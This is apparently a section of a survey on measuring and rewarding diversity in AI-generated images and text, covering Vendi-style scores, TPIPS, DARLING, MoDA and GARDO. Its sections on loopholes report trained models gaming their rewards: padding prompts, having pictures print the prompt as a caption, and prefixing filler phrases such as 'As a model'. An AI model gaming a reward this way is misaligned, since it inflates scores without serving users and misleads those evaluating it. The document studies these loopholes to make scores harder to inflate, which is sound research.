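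#### Copies and balance

The axioms also support one side of a disagreement about copies. Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that, under uniqueness and continuity, it makes no difference which items have duplicates. Suppose a set contains many copies of songs A and B. By uniqueness, replacing one copy of A with a slightly altered B, which duplicates nothing in the set, raises diversity. As the alteration shrinks to zero, continuity implies that replacing a copy of A with an exact copy of B doesn't lower diversity. The same argument with A and B swapped shows that the reverse replacement doesn't lower it either, so the two sets are equally diverse.

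If diversity is the number of distinct songs played, a radio station that plays one song 99 times and another once is as diverse as a station that plays each song 50 times. If the songs have nothing in common, the first station's Vendi score is 1.06 and the second's is 2. Most listeners would also call the second station more diverse, but someone compiling a catalogue of songs might not.

Nehring and Puppe call these the relative and the absolute conceptions of diversity, and suggest connecting them by measuring the expected diversity of a random sample of k items rather than the diversity of the whole set. A listener who hears ten songs can expect 1.10 different ones from the first station and 2.00 from the second. After a thousand songs, the expected number is practically 2 for both. Like the order q, the sample size controls how much weight rare items get, and a larger sample gives them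 more. The sample size is easier to choose than q because it corresponds to something a user does. Nehring and Puppe complain that nobody has explained what q stands for in the world or in the user's preferences.

### Where the weights could come from

A natural reply to Watanabe and Goodman is that people already weight features, because they see the world in much the same way. Stamos defended judgments of overall similarity along these lines in *The Species Problem* (2003). Someone who fails to treat a tiger in the jungle like other tigers will probably be eaten, so evolution would favour a sense of similarity that tracks human needs. This explains well why nobody groups photographs by "poodle or sofa". It also makes human judgments a reasonable source of training data for an encoder.

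Shared perception doesn't fully determine which features count, though. People's judgments of image sets matched the expected answer far more often once Albuquerque and colleagues had named the attribute to judge, so perception alone hadn't selected it. Medin and two colleagues pointed out in 1993 that if stripes had enough weight, a zebra would be more similar to a barber's pole than to a horse, and that which features matter varies with the task.

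Training and experience also change how much weight a person gives each feature. A beginner may see photographs of ten species of small brown bird as ten pictures of one kind of bird, while a birdwatcher sees ten kinds. Expertise can also reduce the count. Ten long-division exercises may look like ten different problems to a child learning the method and like one problem to an adult. In either case, a single score can't match both people's judgments, and it isn't clear that it should always match the expert's. A publisher choosing pictures for a children's book would do better with the beginner's weights.

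Averaging over many people doesn't resolve such disagreements. Suppose half of the users care only about breeds and half only about backgrounds, so the average weight on each is 0.5. A set with one breed on ten backgrounds and a set with ten breeds on one background then both have a diversity of 5.5, although every user considers one of them ten times as diverse as the other.

A definite purpose is a better source of weights. When Chen and colleagues measured how many maths problems a model solved within ten attempts, they didn't have to list the features that make solutions usefully different. But the result applies only to that purpose. A teacher who wants ten ways to explain a solution would learn little from it, because ten identical correct solutions would pass the test.

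Even a clear purpose may leave some weights undecided. Nehring and Puppe describe a conservation agency that can save either a species of rhinoceros or a unique local species that still has many distant relatives. Biologists can estimate how likely each species' relatives are to survive, but the agency must still decide how much the features of a rhinoceros are worth and how much to discount later benefits. Nehring and Puppe's theory also suits cases where the relevant features are easier to list. Ammann and colleagues apply it to sets of preferences, where one feature might be ranking a particular option first.

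### The level at which novelty counts

Features also exist at different levels of detail, from single pixels to the plot of a story, and a user has to decide at which level a change counts as something new. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on why people value novelty, *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), gives the example of playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever. Even if the pixels have a slightly different colour each time, the player is still doing the same thing.

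Yudkowsky proposes that people should look for novelty at a middle level. Breathing repeats endlessly, but it is too simple to vary and it supports everything else. At the other extreme, changing one's beliefs in response to evidence is so general that repeating it still leaves room for endless variety. The things that ought to change lie between these two. As a first approximation, he calls something novel if it contains something a person can learn that earlier insights don't cover. He is describing how boredom should work in the long run, and doubts that the brain actually produces boredom this way.

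One of his thought experiments shows that how varied something is depends on the level at which it is described. A conscious chess program plays new opponents, reaches new positions and never seems to repeat itself. Then it gains the ability to watch its own code run, and finds that although the positions still vary, the code goes through the same steps of sorting and evaluating moves in every game.

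Yudkowsky doesn't think every intelligent being would choose the same level. Aliens with a narrower definition of sameness might be satisfied by pixels of a slightly different shade, and humans would find most of their civilization repetitive. Aliens who grew bored more easily than humans might look at one day in one person's life and ignore the rest of humanity. He considers the preference for middle-level novelty a human value that people hold for its own sake. He answers the objection that any rational agent needs to explore by arguing that an agent with a simple goal would explore less and less, then repeat the best method it had found.

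Readers of the essay disagreed about whether humans share this value. One asked whether it was Yudkowsky's own concept of boredom, since many people seem happy to keep winning with the same approach for years and want new things mainly as signs of status. Another pointed to people who have played *Mario Kart* thousands of times and still enjoy it. A third replied that most lives probably do change enough from year to year to teach people something, and that real repetition on the scale of a video game would be unbearable. These are opinions from a comment thread, offered without data, but they suggest that even people who share a culture may not agree on how much has to change before something counts as new.

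The definition of variety also depends on who is learning. In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky observes that learning uses up novelty, because nobody can have the same insight twice. He jokes that a person could avoid running out by becoming so bad at generalizing that every table leg was a new challenge to carve. Similarly, an encoder that placed every table leg far from the others would give a set of table legs a high diversity score. A commenter added that if people could copy insights directly between brains, an insight would have to be new to everyone before discovering it was fun.

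## How scores can be made harder to inflate

If a user wants a score to reflect variety in breed but not background, the similarity function has to compare images by breed and ignore the background. Naming the attribute in the input made little difference with CLIP and PaLI, so doing that with an ordinary encoder isn't enough. Robust encoders resist faint pixel patterns, but differences in background can still raise the score. A more direct approach is to train the similarity function on people's answers about the specific attribute.

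### Similarity along a named axis

In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) trained such a measure, TPIPS, on about a million human judgements. They generated groups of three related images and asked five people which image differed most in a named aspect, such as lighting or pose. The researchers dropped that aspect for a group if three or more people couldn't tell.

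TPIPS is a model that accepts images and text, which they trained further on these answers. Let s₂₃ be the similarity it gives to images 2 and 3 along the axis. The predicted probability that people choose image 1 as the odd one out is

$$p_1=\frac{e^{s_{23}/\tau}}{e^{s_{12}/\tau}+e^{s_{13}/\tau}+e^{s_{23}/\tau}}$$

where τ controls how sharply the prediction favours the highest similarity. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities match the votes. The same three images can have a different odd one out for colour than for pose, so the model has to use the text.

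Wang and colleagues also tested TPIPS on the output of 17 image-processing methods not used in its training. They report that TPIPS matched people's choices better than the existing models they compared it with.

The predicted votes depend only on the differences between similarities. Suppose images 2 and 3 have a similarity of 0.9 and the other two pairs 0.5. Lowering all three values by 0.3 leaves every predicted vote unchanged but raises the Vendi score from 1.90 to 2.58. TPIPS can therefore support a comparison between two sets, but its training does not justify reading the score as a count of distinct images.

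#### Using TPIPS as a reward

*T-DIG* uses TPIPS as a diversity reward. A user enters a prompt and an axis, a language model writes several more specific prompts, and an image generator turns each into a picture. Training changes only the language model. For K pictures with a Vendi score of VS, the reward for diversity is

$$D=\frac{\text{VS}-1}{K-1}$$

The score is 0 for identical pictures and 1 for completely dissimilar ones. All the pictures in a set start from the same noise during training, so the optimizer can raise the score only by changing the words, not by adding a faint pattern directly to the pixels.

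The table shows D averaged over four image generators, with K = 4, and the same quantity computed with DreamSim, which ignores the axis. The last column gives the range of average human ratings for variety along the requested axis. CADS is an earlier method that adds noise to the generator's internal representation of the prompt.

| Method | D with DreamSim | D with TPIPS | Human rating out of 10 |
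|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 0.28 | 0.17 | 2.4 to 3.9 |
| CADS | 0.52 | 0.29 | 3.9 to 5.1 |
| Language model before training | 0.35 | 0.28 | 5.6 to 6.9 |
| Language model after training | 0.48 | 0.37 | 7.4 to 8.3 |

DreamSim ranks CADS first, although people rated the CADS sets well below those of either language model. TPIPS correctly ranks the trained model first but scores CADS and the untrained model about equally, so its score probably still rises somewhat with differences off the axis. The human ratings support this inference only indirectly, because raters compared each method only with the trained model.

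*T-DIG* reports that training raised diversity along the requested axis, as measured by D, to 2.3 times the level of independent sampling. The average Vendi score rose from about 1.5 to 2.1 out of 4, which is a real improvement but a smaller ratio.

People found the trained model's sets more varied than a rival's in 64% to 96% of comparisons, depending on the generator and the rival. The model's sets in these comparisons were generated with the effect of training scaled down to half strength, which barely changed its average D (0.36). The 405 test requests were spread over four generators and four rival methods, so each percentage is based on about 25 comparisons. A single result of 64% therefore has a standard error of about 10 points, but chance is much less likely to explain all sixteen results.

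Most of the competing systems had no information about the requested axis, so the untrained language model is the fairest comparison. The trained model's set was both more varied and at least as faithful to the prompt in 48% to 58% of comparisons with the untrained model. The rest include ties and split votes as well as losses.

#### Loopholes and penalties

The language model raised D in several ways without giving users what they wanted. *T-DIG* shows what happened when its developers, using the generator FLUX.2 [klein], added penalties one at a time.

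| Training reward | D | Match with prompt | Predicted preference | Words per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.333 | 0.865 | 12.34 | 18 |
| Diversity only | 0.617 | 0.228 | 1.44 | 90 |
| Alignment penalty added | 0.458 | 0.857 | 11.64 | 123 |
| Length penalty added | 0.475 | 0.845 | 11.38 | 34 |
| Preference penalty added | 0.454 | 0.849 | 12.35 | 29 |

When diversity was the only reward, the pictures stopped following the prompt. The full reward includes an alignment penalty, which uses a model that estimates the probability that a picture shows what the user asked for. The penalty applies when a picture scores below the average of independent samples for the same prompt. It has a weight of 2, so a drop of 0.6 subtracts 1.2 from the reward, more than the largest possible reward for diversity.

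The language model then wrote very long prompts. The extra details didn't contradict the user's request, so the alignment penalty didn't apply, but they made the pictures differ in ways the user hadn't asked for. The length penalty discourages prompts more than 20 words longer than the user's own.

Next, the language model began producing instructions for the generator to print the user's prompt as a caption inside the picture. This raised the alignment score without improving what the picture showed. To prevent it, the developers added a penalty based on the human-preference model HPSv3.

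The final reward kept 43% of the increase in D that the diversity-only reward had produced. Some of that 43% may still be inflation, since further training led the model to add extra people or excessive detail. One user who asked for different styles of yukata, a light kimono, complained that mostly the colours changed. The penalties prevent the tricks that the developers found within 800 training steps, so developers need to check the pictures again whenever they use a new generator or train for longer.

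### Variety that comes from the prompts

A generator can get a high score because users gave it varied prompts. The conditional Vendi score, which Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Conditional Vendi Score*, separates this variety from what the generator adds. It uses two similarity matrices, K_X for the outputs and K_T for their prompts:

$$\text{Conditional Vendi}=\exp\Big(H\big(\tfrac{1}{n}K_X\circ K_T\big)-H\big(\tfrac{1}{n}K_T\big)\Big)$$

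H is the entropy of a matrix's eigenvalues, and ∘ means multiplying two matrices entry by entry. The first entropy measures the variety of the prompts and outputs together, and the second measures the variety of the prompts alone. The ordinary Vendi score equals the conditional score multiplied by a factor for the information that prompts and outputs share.

The earlier example of ten image classes generated with weak and strong guidance shows the effect. If each class has one prompt and the ten prompts are completely dissimilar, the conditional score is the score within a class.

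| | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Vendi score | 29.6 | 30.9 |
| Conditional Vendi score | 4.24 | 3.24 |
| Factor due to the prompts | 7.0 | 9.5 |

The conditional score reverses the ranking and favours weak guidance, which produces more variety for each request.

Jalali and colleagues found a similar reversal in DALL-E 3 pictures of dogs and birds. The ordinary score was higher when the prompts placed one dog and one bird in many scenes, but the conditional score was higher when similar prompts produced many breeds.

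The conditional score doesn't help when every output comes from the same prompt, because it then equals the ordinary score. If each output has its own completely dissimilar prompt, the conditional score is 1 whatever the generator produces. It is most useful between these extremes, when prompts are repeated or related. Even then, a generator can raise the score by varying backgrounds that the prompts don't specify, because the score doesn't account for which features matter.

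It also needs a large sample, because the combined calculation has about 262,000 dimensions when images and prompts have 512 coordinates each. Jalali and colleagues therefore propose a truncated version, like the one for the ordinary score, and an order-2 version, whose error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

Scendi, the method that Ospanov and colleagues used on photographs with printed words, removes the prompt's contribution from the embeddings instead. Let C_II be the covariance of the image embeddings, C_TT that of the prompt embeddings, and C_IT the covariance between the two. What remains after the best linear prediction of the images from the prompts is

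$$C_{II}-C_{IT}\,C_{TT}^{-1}\,C_{TI}$$

This expression is called the Schur complement, and Scendi measures the variety left in it. For pictures of cats, Scendi rose along with the ordinary Vendi score when the prompts didn't mention breeds. When the prompts named the breeds, Scendi did not rise.

Small samples cause a problem for this method too. If 100 pictures come from 100 different prompts, a linear prediction with 512 coordinates can usually fit every picture exactly, which leaves nothing to measure unless the calculation limits how closely the prediction follows the data.

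### Replacing distance with a yes-or-no judgement

Embedding distances give partial credit for slight differences, and these can add up to raise the score. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DARLING, a training method for language models that instead uses a classifier to decide whether two responses mean the same thing. A response's diversity is the share of the other responses classified as different from it in meaning.

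In one example, the model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the double meaning of "bug". Each of those two has a diversity of 2/3, because one of the three other jokes is equivalent to it. The remaining two jokes each have a diversity of 1. Ten rewordings of one joke would all have a diversity of 0 if the classifier recognised them as equivalent.

The classifier learned from pairs of responses that people had labelled. An earlier version, made for the NoveltyBench benchmark, could process only 512 tokens. Li and colleagues used the same labels to train a new version that can process 8,192.

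A yes-or-no judgement can be exploited because it gives a response full credit as soon as the classifier calls it different, so an optimizer needs to find only the smallest change that alters the classifier's decision. One of the paper's examples may show such a change. A user asks for one website that sells leather wallets and says that no reasoning is necessary. In four attempts, the trained model recommends Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long explanation.

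Li and colleagues consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct because the explanations differ. A shopper would more likely treat them as one suggestion and count three in total. If the classifier also counts them as distinct, the model can raise its diversity score by generating a new explanation for an answer it has already given.

DARLING multiplies diversity by a quality reward, so an original but worthless response scores low. Adding the two would let a very unusual response make up for poor quality. But multiplication can't prevent padding that the quality reward doesn't penalize. For example, a model trained with DQO added unrelated problems to its correct answers.

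With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary training reduced the number of distinct responses on NoveltyBench from 5.28 to 2.08, while DARLING raised it to 5.49. The result is encouraging, but the benchmark's classifier and the one used in DARLING were trained on the same labels, so both could make the same mistakes.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) provides a more independent check. It trained Qwen3-8B with DARLING on two collections of prompts and measured the distance between sentence embeddings of the model's answers to open-ended questions. The distance rose from 0.132 to 0.203 with one collection and to 0.185 with the other. Average accuracy on ordinary benchmarks fell from 62.9% to 57.9% with the first and stayed about the same with the second. DARLING evidently affects more than its own classifier's scores, though the loss of accuracy depends on the training prompts.

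### Making the diversity reward depend on quality

MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, gives no diversity reward to answers below a minimum quality. The model answers each prompt six times, each time with a different instruction that gives only a role number ("You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on). Each answer is rewarded for its embedding distance from the nearest other answer, so identical answers get no diversity reward.

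MoDA gives no diversity reward to an answer that scores below a minimum set for each prompt, however unusual the answer is. To set the minimum, it uses a reward model to score five answers from the original language model, then takes the lowest score and adds a fraction of the gap between the average and the highest. MoDA also penalizes excessive length, answers in the wrong language, and formatting faults such as repeating the role label.

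The next table shows why the gate matters. Vendi scores are for ten answers to each open-ended question, and accuracy is the average over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Vendi score | Accuracy with roles | Accuracy without roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.83 | not reported | 62.9% |
| Diversity only | 9.77 | 10.7% | 61.1% |
| Quality + 1 × diversity | 2.33 | 68.0% | 67.4% |
| Quality + 10 × diversity | 9.64 | 5.7% | 64.5% |
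| MoDA | 2.69 | 71.6% | 73.2% |

The model trained only for diversity has a nearly perfect Vendi score but answers almost everything wrong when it uses the roles. Simply adding quality and diversity works reasonably well with a weight of 1 but fails with a weight of 10. MoDA uses a weight of 100 without collapsing, so its gate makes training much less sensitive to the choice of weight.

MoDA's Vendi score of 9.04 on open-ended questions, reached when the model reasoned before answering, deserves more suspicion than the paper gives it. The paper reports the score next to an accuracy of 76.8%, but that accuracy was measured on benchmark questions answered without roles. The same measure would have missed the collapse of the model trained only for diversity, which scored 61.1%, close to the original model's 62.9%.

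NoveltyBench also rates the varied answers themselves. For the reasoning version, its quality score fell from 4.90 with the original model to 3.39 with MoDA, even though the benchmark is designed to reward several distinct good answers. Some of the 9.04 therefore probably comes from answers that are different but worse.

A simpler test supports the version without reasoning. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, MoDA gave 40 different shades and the original model gave 18. Other examples are more mixed. When asked for a reply to the chess opening 1. b3, two of the six roles gave the same move with identical text, and another gave a move for White instead of Black.

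The quality gate can also have a loophole. After MoDA training, GLM-4-9B started its answers with pointless phrases such as "As a model", because the reward model tends to give higher scores to longer text. Removing these phrases raised its NoveltyBench quality score from 2.74 to 3.30. GLM-4-9B also switched languages so often that the researchers had to increase the language penalty at least a hundredfold.

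#### Weighting only the better images

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a related rule for image generators. An image's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for its group. GARDO multiplies each positive advantage by the image's DINOv3 distance to the nearest other image in the group, and leaves negative advantages unchanged.

For example, an image with an advantage of 0.5 and a distance of 0.4 ends up with 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, while a near-copy with the same advantage and a distance of 0.01 ends up with 0.005. A bad image with an advantage of −0.5 keeps that value even if nothing else looks like it. DIVER similarly gives its reward only to correct answers.

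The weighting raised average pairwise distance from 0.200 to 0.250 on a task that requires pictures of specified objects, while the task score stayed at 0.95. The original generator's distance was 0.218. He and colleagues do not name a second encoder for this measurement, so an unknown part of the increase may be specific to DINOv3. Scores from a separate model of human preferences also rose, from 8.61 to 9.27, so the added variety probably did not consist mainly of ugly pictures.

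### Checking with other encoders

A held-out encoder can reveal inflation if it doesn't share the weakness that raised the score. For example, in the experiment that optimized the noise of SDXL-Turbo, only a little over a third of the gain remained when DreamSim replaced DINOv2 as the scoring encoder. Adding DreamSim to the objective might improve the pictures, but the check would then need another encoder. Training against several encoders makes inflation harder only as long as the optimizer can't find a change that inflates the scores from all of them.

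Agreement between encoders is weak evidence of real variety if they were trained on the same data. Suppose five encoders each have a 30% chance of failing to detect a certain kind of inflation. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, but it is higher if shared training data makes them tend to fail together.

Suppose five encoders each miss the inflation 30% of the time, and half of each encoder's misses have a shared cause, such as captions that often repeat the words visible in a picture. Then all five miss it together at least 15% of the time. Adding more encoders with the same flaw would not lower this minimum.

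A second encoder trained on different data helps only if the inflated score comes from the first encoder's mistakes. *Forty Shades of Blue* used a separate network, built on another sentence encoder, to judge whether answers differed. That network scored the original model 0.400 and the model trained only for diversity 0.656, the highest of any version. The wrong answers really did differ from each other, so a second measure of difference could not detect the failure, which was immediately clear from the model's accuracy.

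The best check therefore depends on which loophole is likely. CLIP would probably have been poor at detecting the captions printed inside pictures, because it responds strongly to printed words. The preference model worked better because people dislike such captions.

He et al. use disagreement between reward models to find suspicious images during training. They calculate how often each image beats the others in its batch on the reward they are optimizing, then subtract its average win rate under two other reward models. The roughly 10% of images with the largest difference get an extra penalty for departing from the original generator. A laboratory could look for inflated diversity in a similar way, by reading or viewing the sets whose rank is much higher with the training encoder than with other encoders.

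### A worked reporting protocol

Suppose a laboratory wants to know which of two image generators, A or B, produces a wider range of dog breeds. The numbers in this example are made up. The laboratory records its choices before it scores any pictures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Axis | Breed. Background, pose and lighting do not count. |
| Encoder | Name, version, image size and any processing of the pictures |
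| Kernel | Cosine similarity |
| Bandwidth | None for cosine. For a Gaussian kernel, the value of σ and the reference pictures used to choose it |
| Order | 1, with order 2 as a second result |
| Sample size | 100 prompts that don't name a breed, 8 pictures per prompt, one score per prompt |
| Optimization | Whether anyone trained either generator or selected its pictures with this score, and with which encoder |
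| Held-out check | A second encoder with different training data, and a human comparison by breed |

Scoring each prompt separately keeps differences between prompts out of the score. When two generators are compared, both must also supply the same number of pictures, since larger sets tend to score higher.

The laboratory then scores three control sets of eight pictures. The table assumes that every pair within a set has the same cosine similarity.

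| Control set | Similarity | Cosine, order 1 | Cosine, order 2 | Gaussian, σ = 0.5, order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of one picture | 0.98 | 1.13 | 1.04 | 1.46 |
| One breed, eight backgrounds | 0.7 | 2.96 | 1.81 | 6.41 |
| Eight breeds, one background | 0.4 | 5.55 | 3.77 | 7.80 |

These sets show what a score means with a particular encoder and kernel. With cosine similarity at order 1, a set that scores near 3 might contain only one breed. With the Gaussian kernel, a set with one breed can score 6.41 out of 8, so that bandwidth would be a poor choice here. If the set with one breed scored higher than the set with eight, the laboratory would need another encoder.

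Suppose generator A scores 4.6 and generator B 3.4 with cosine similarity at order 1. A is at 0.63 and B at 0.17 on a scale where the control set with one breed on eight backgrounds is 0 and the control set with eight breeds on one background is 1. This scale also allows a rough comparison with the held-out encoder. If that encoder gives the control sets scores of 1.8 and 3.2, and gives A 2.1 and B 2.0, then A is at 0.21 and B at 0.14, so A's lead falls from 0.46 to 0.07.

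In the human comparison, people see one set from each generator side by side, in random order. They count the breeds in each set, then choose the more varied one or declare a tie. About 200 comparisons, not counting ties, give an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60% to 40%.

If people choose A in 104 of 200 comparisons, chance could easily explain the result. The laboratory should then report that it found no clear difference in the variety of breeds, even though A's original score was 35% higher. It should also publish some of the sets so readers can look for the feature that the first encoder counted.
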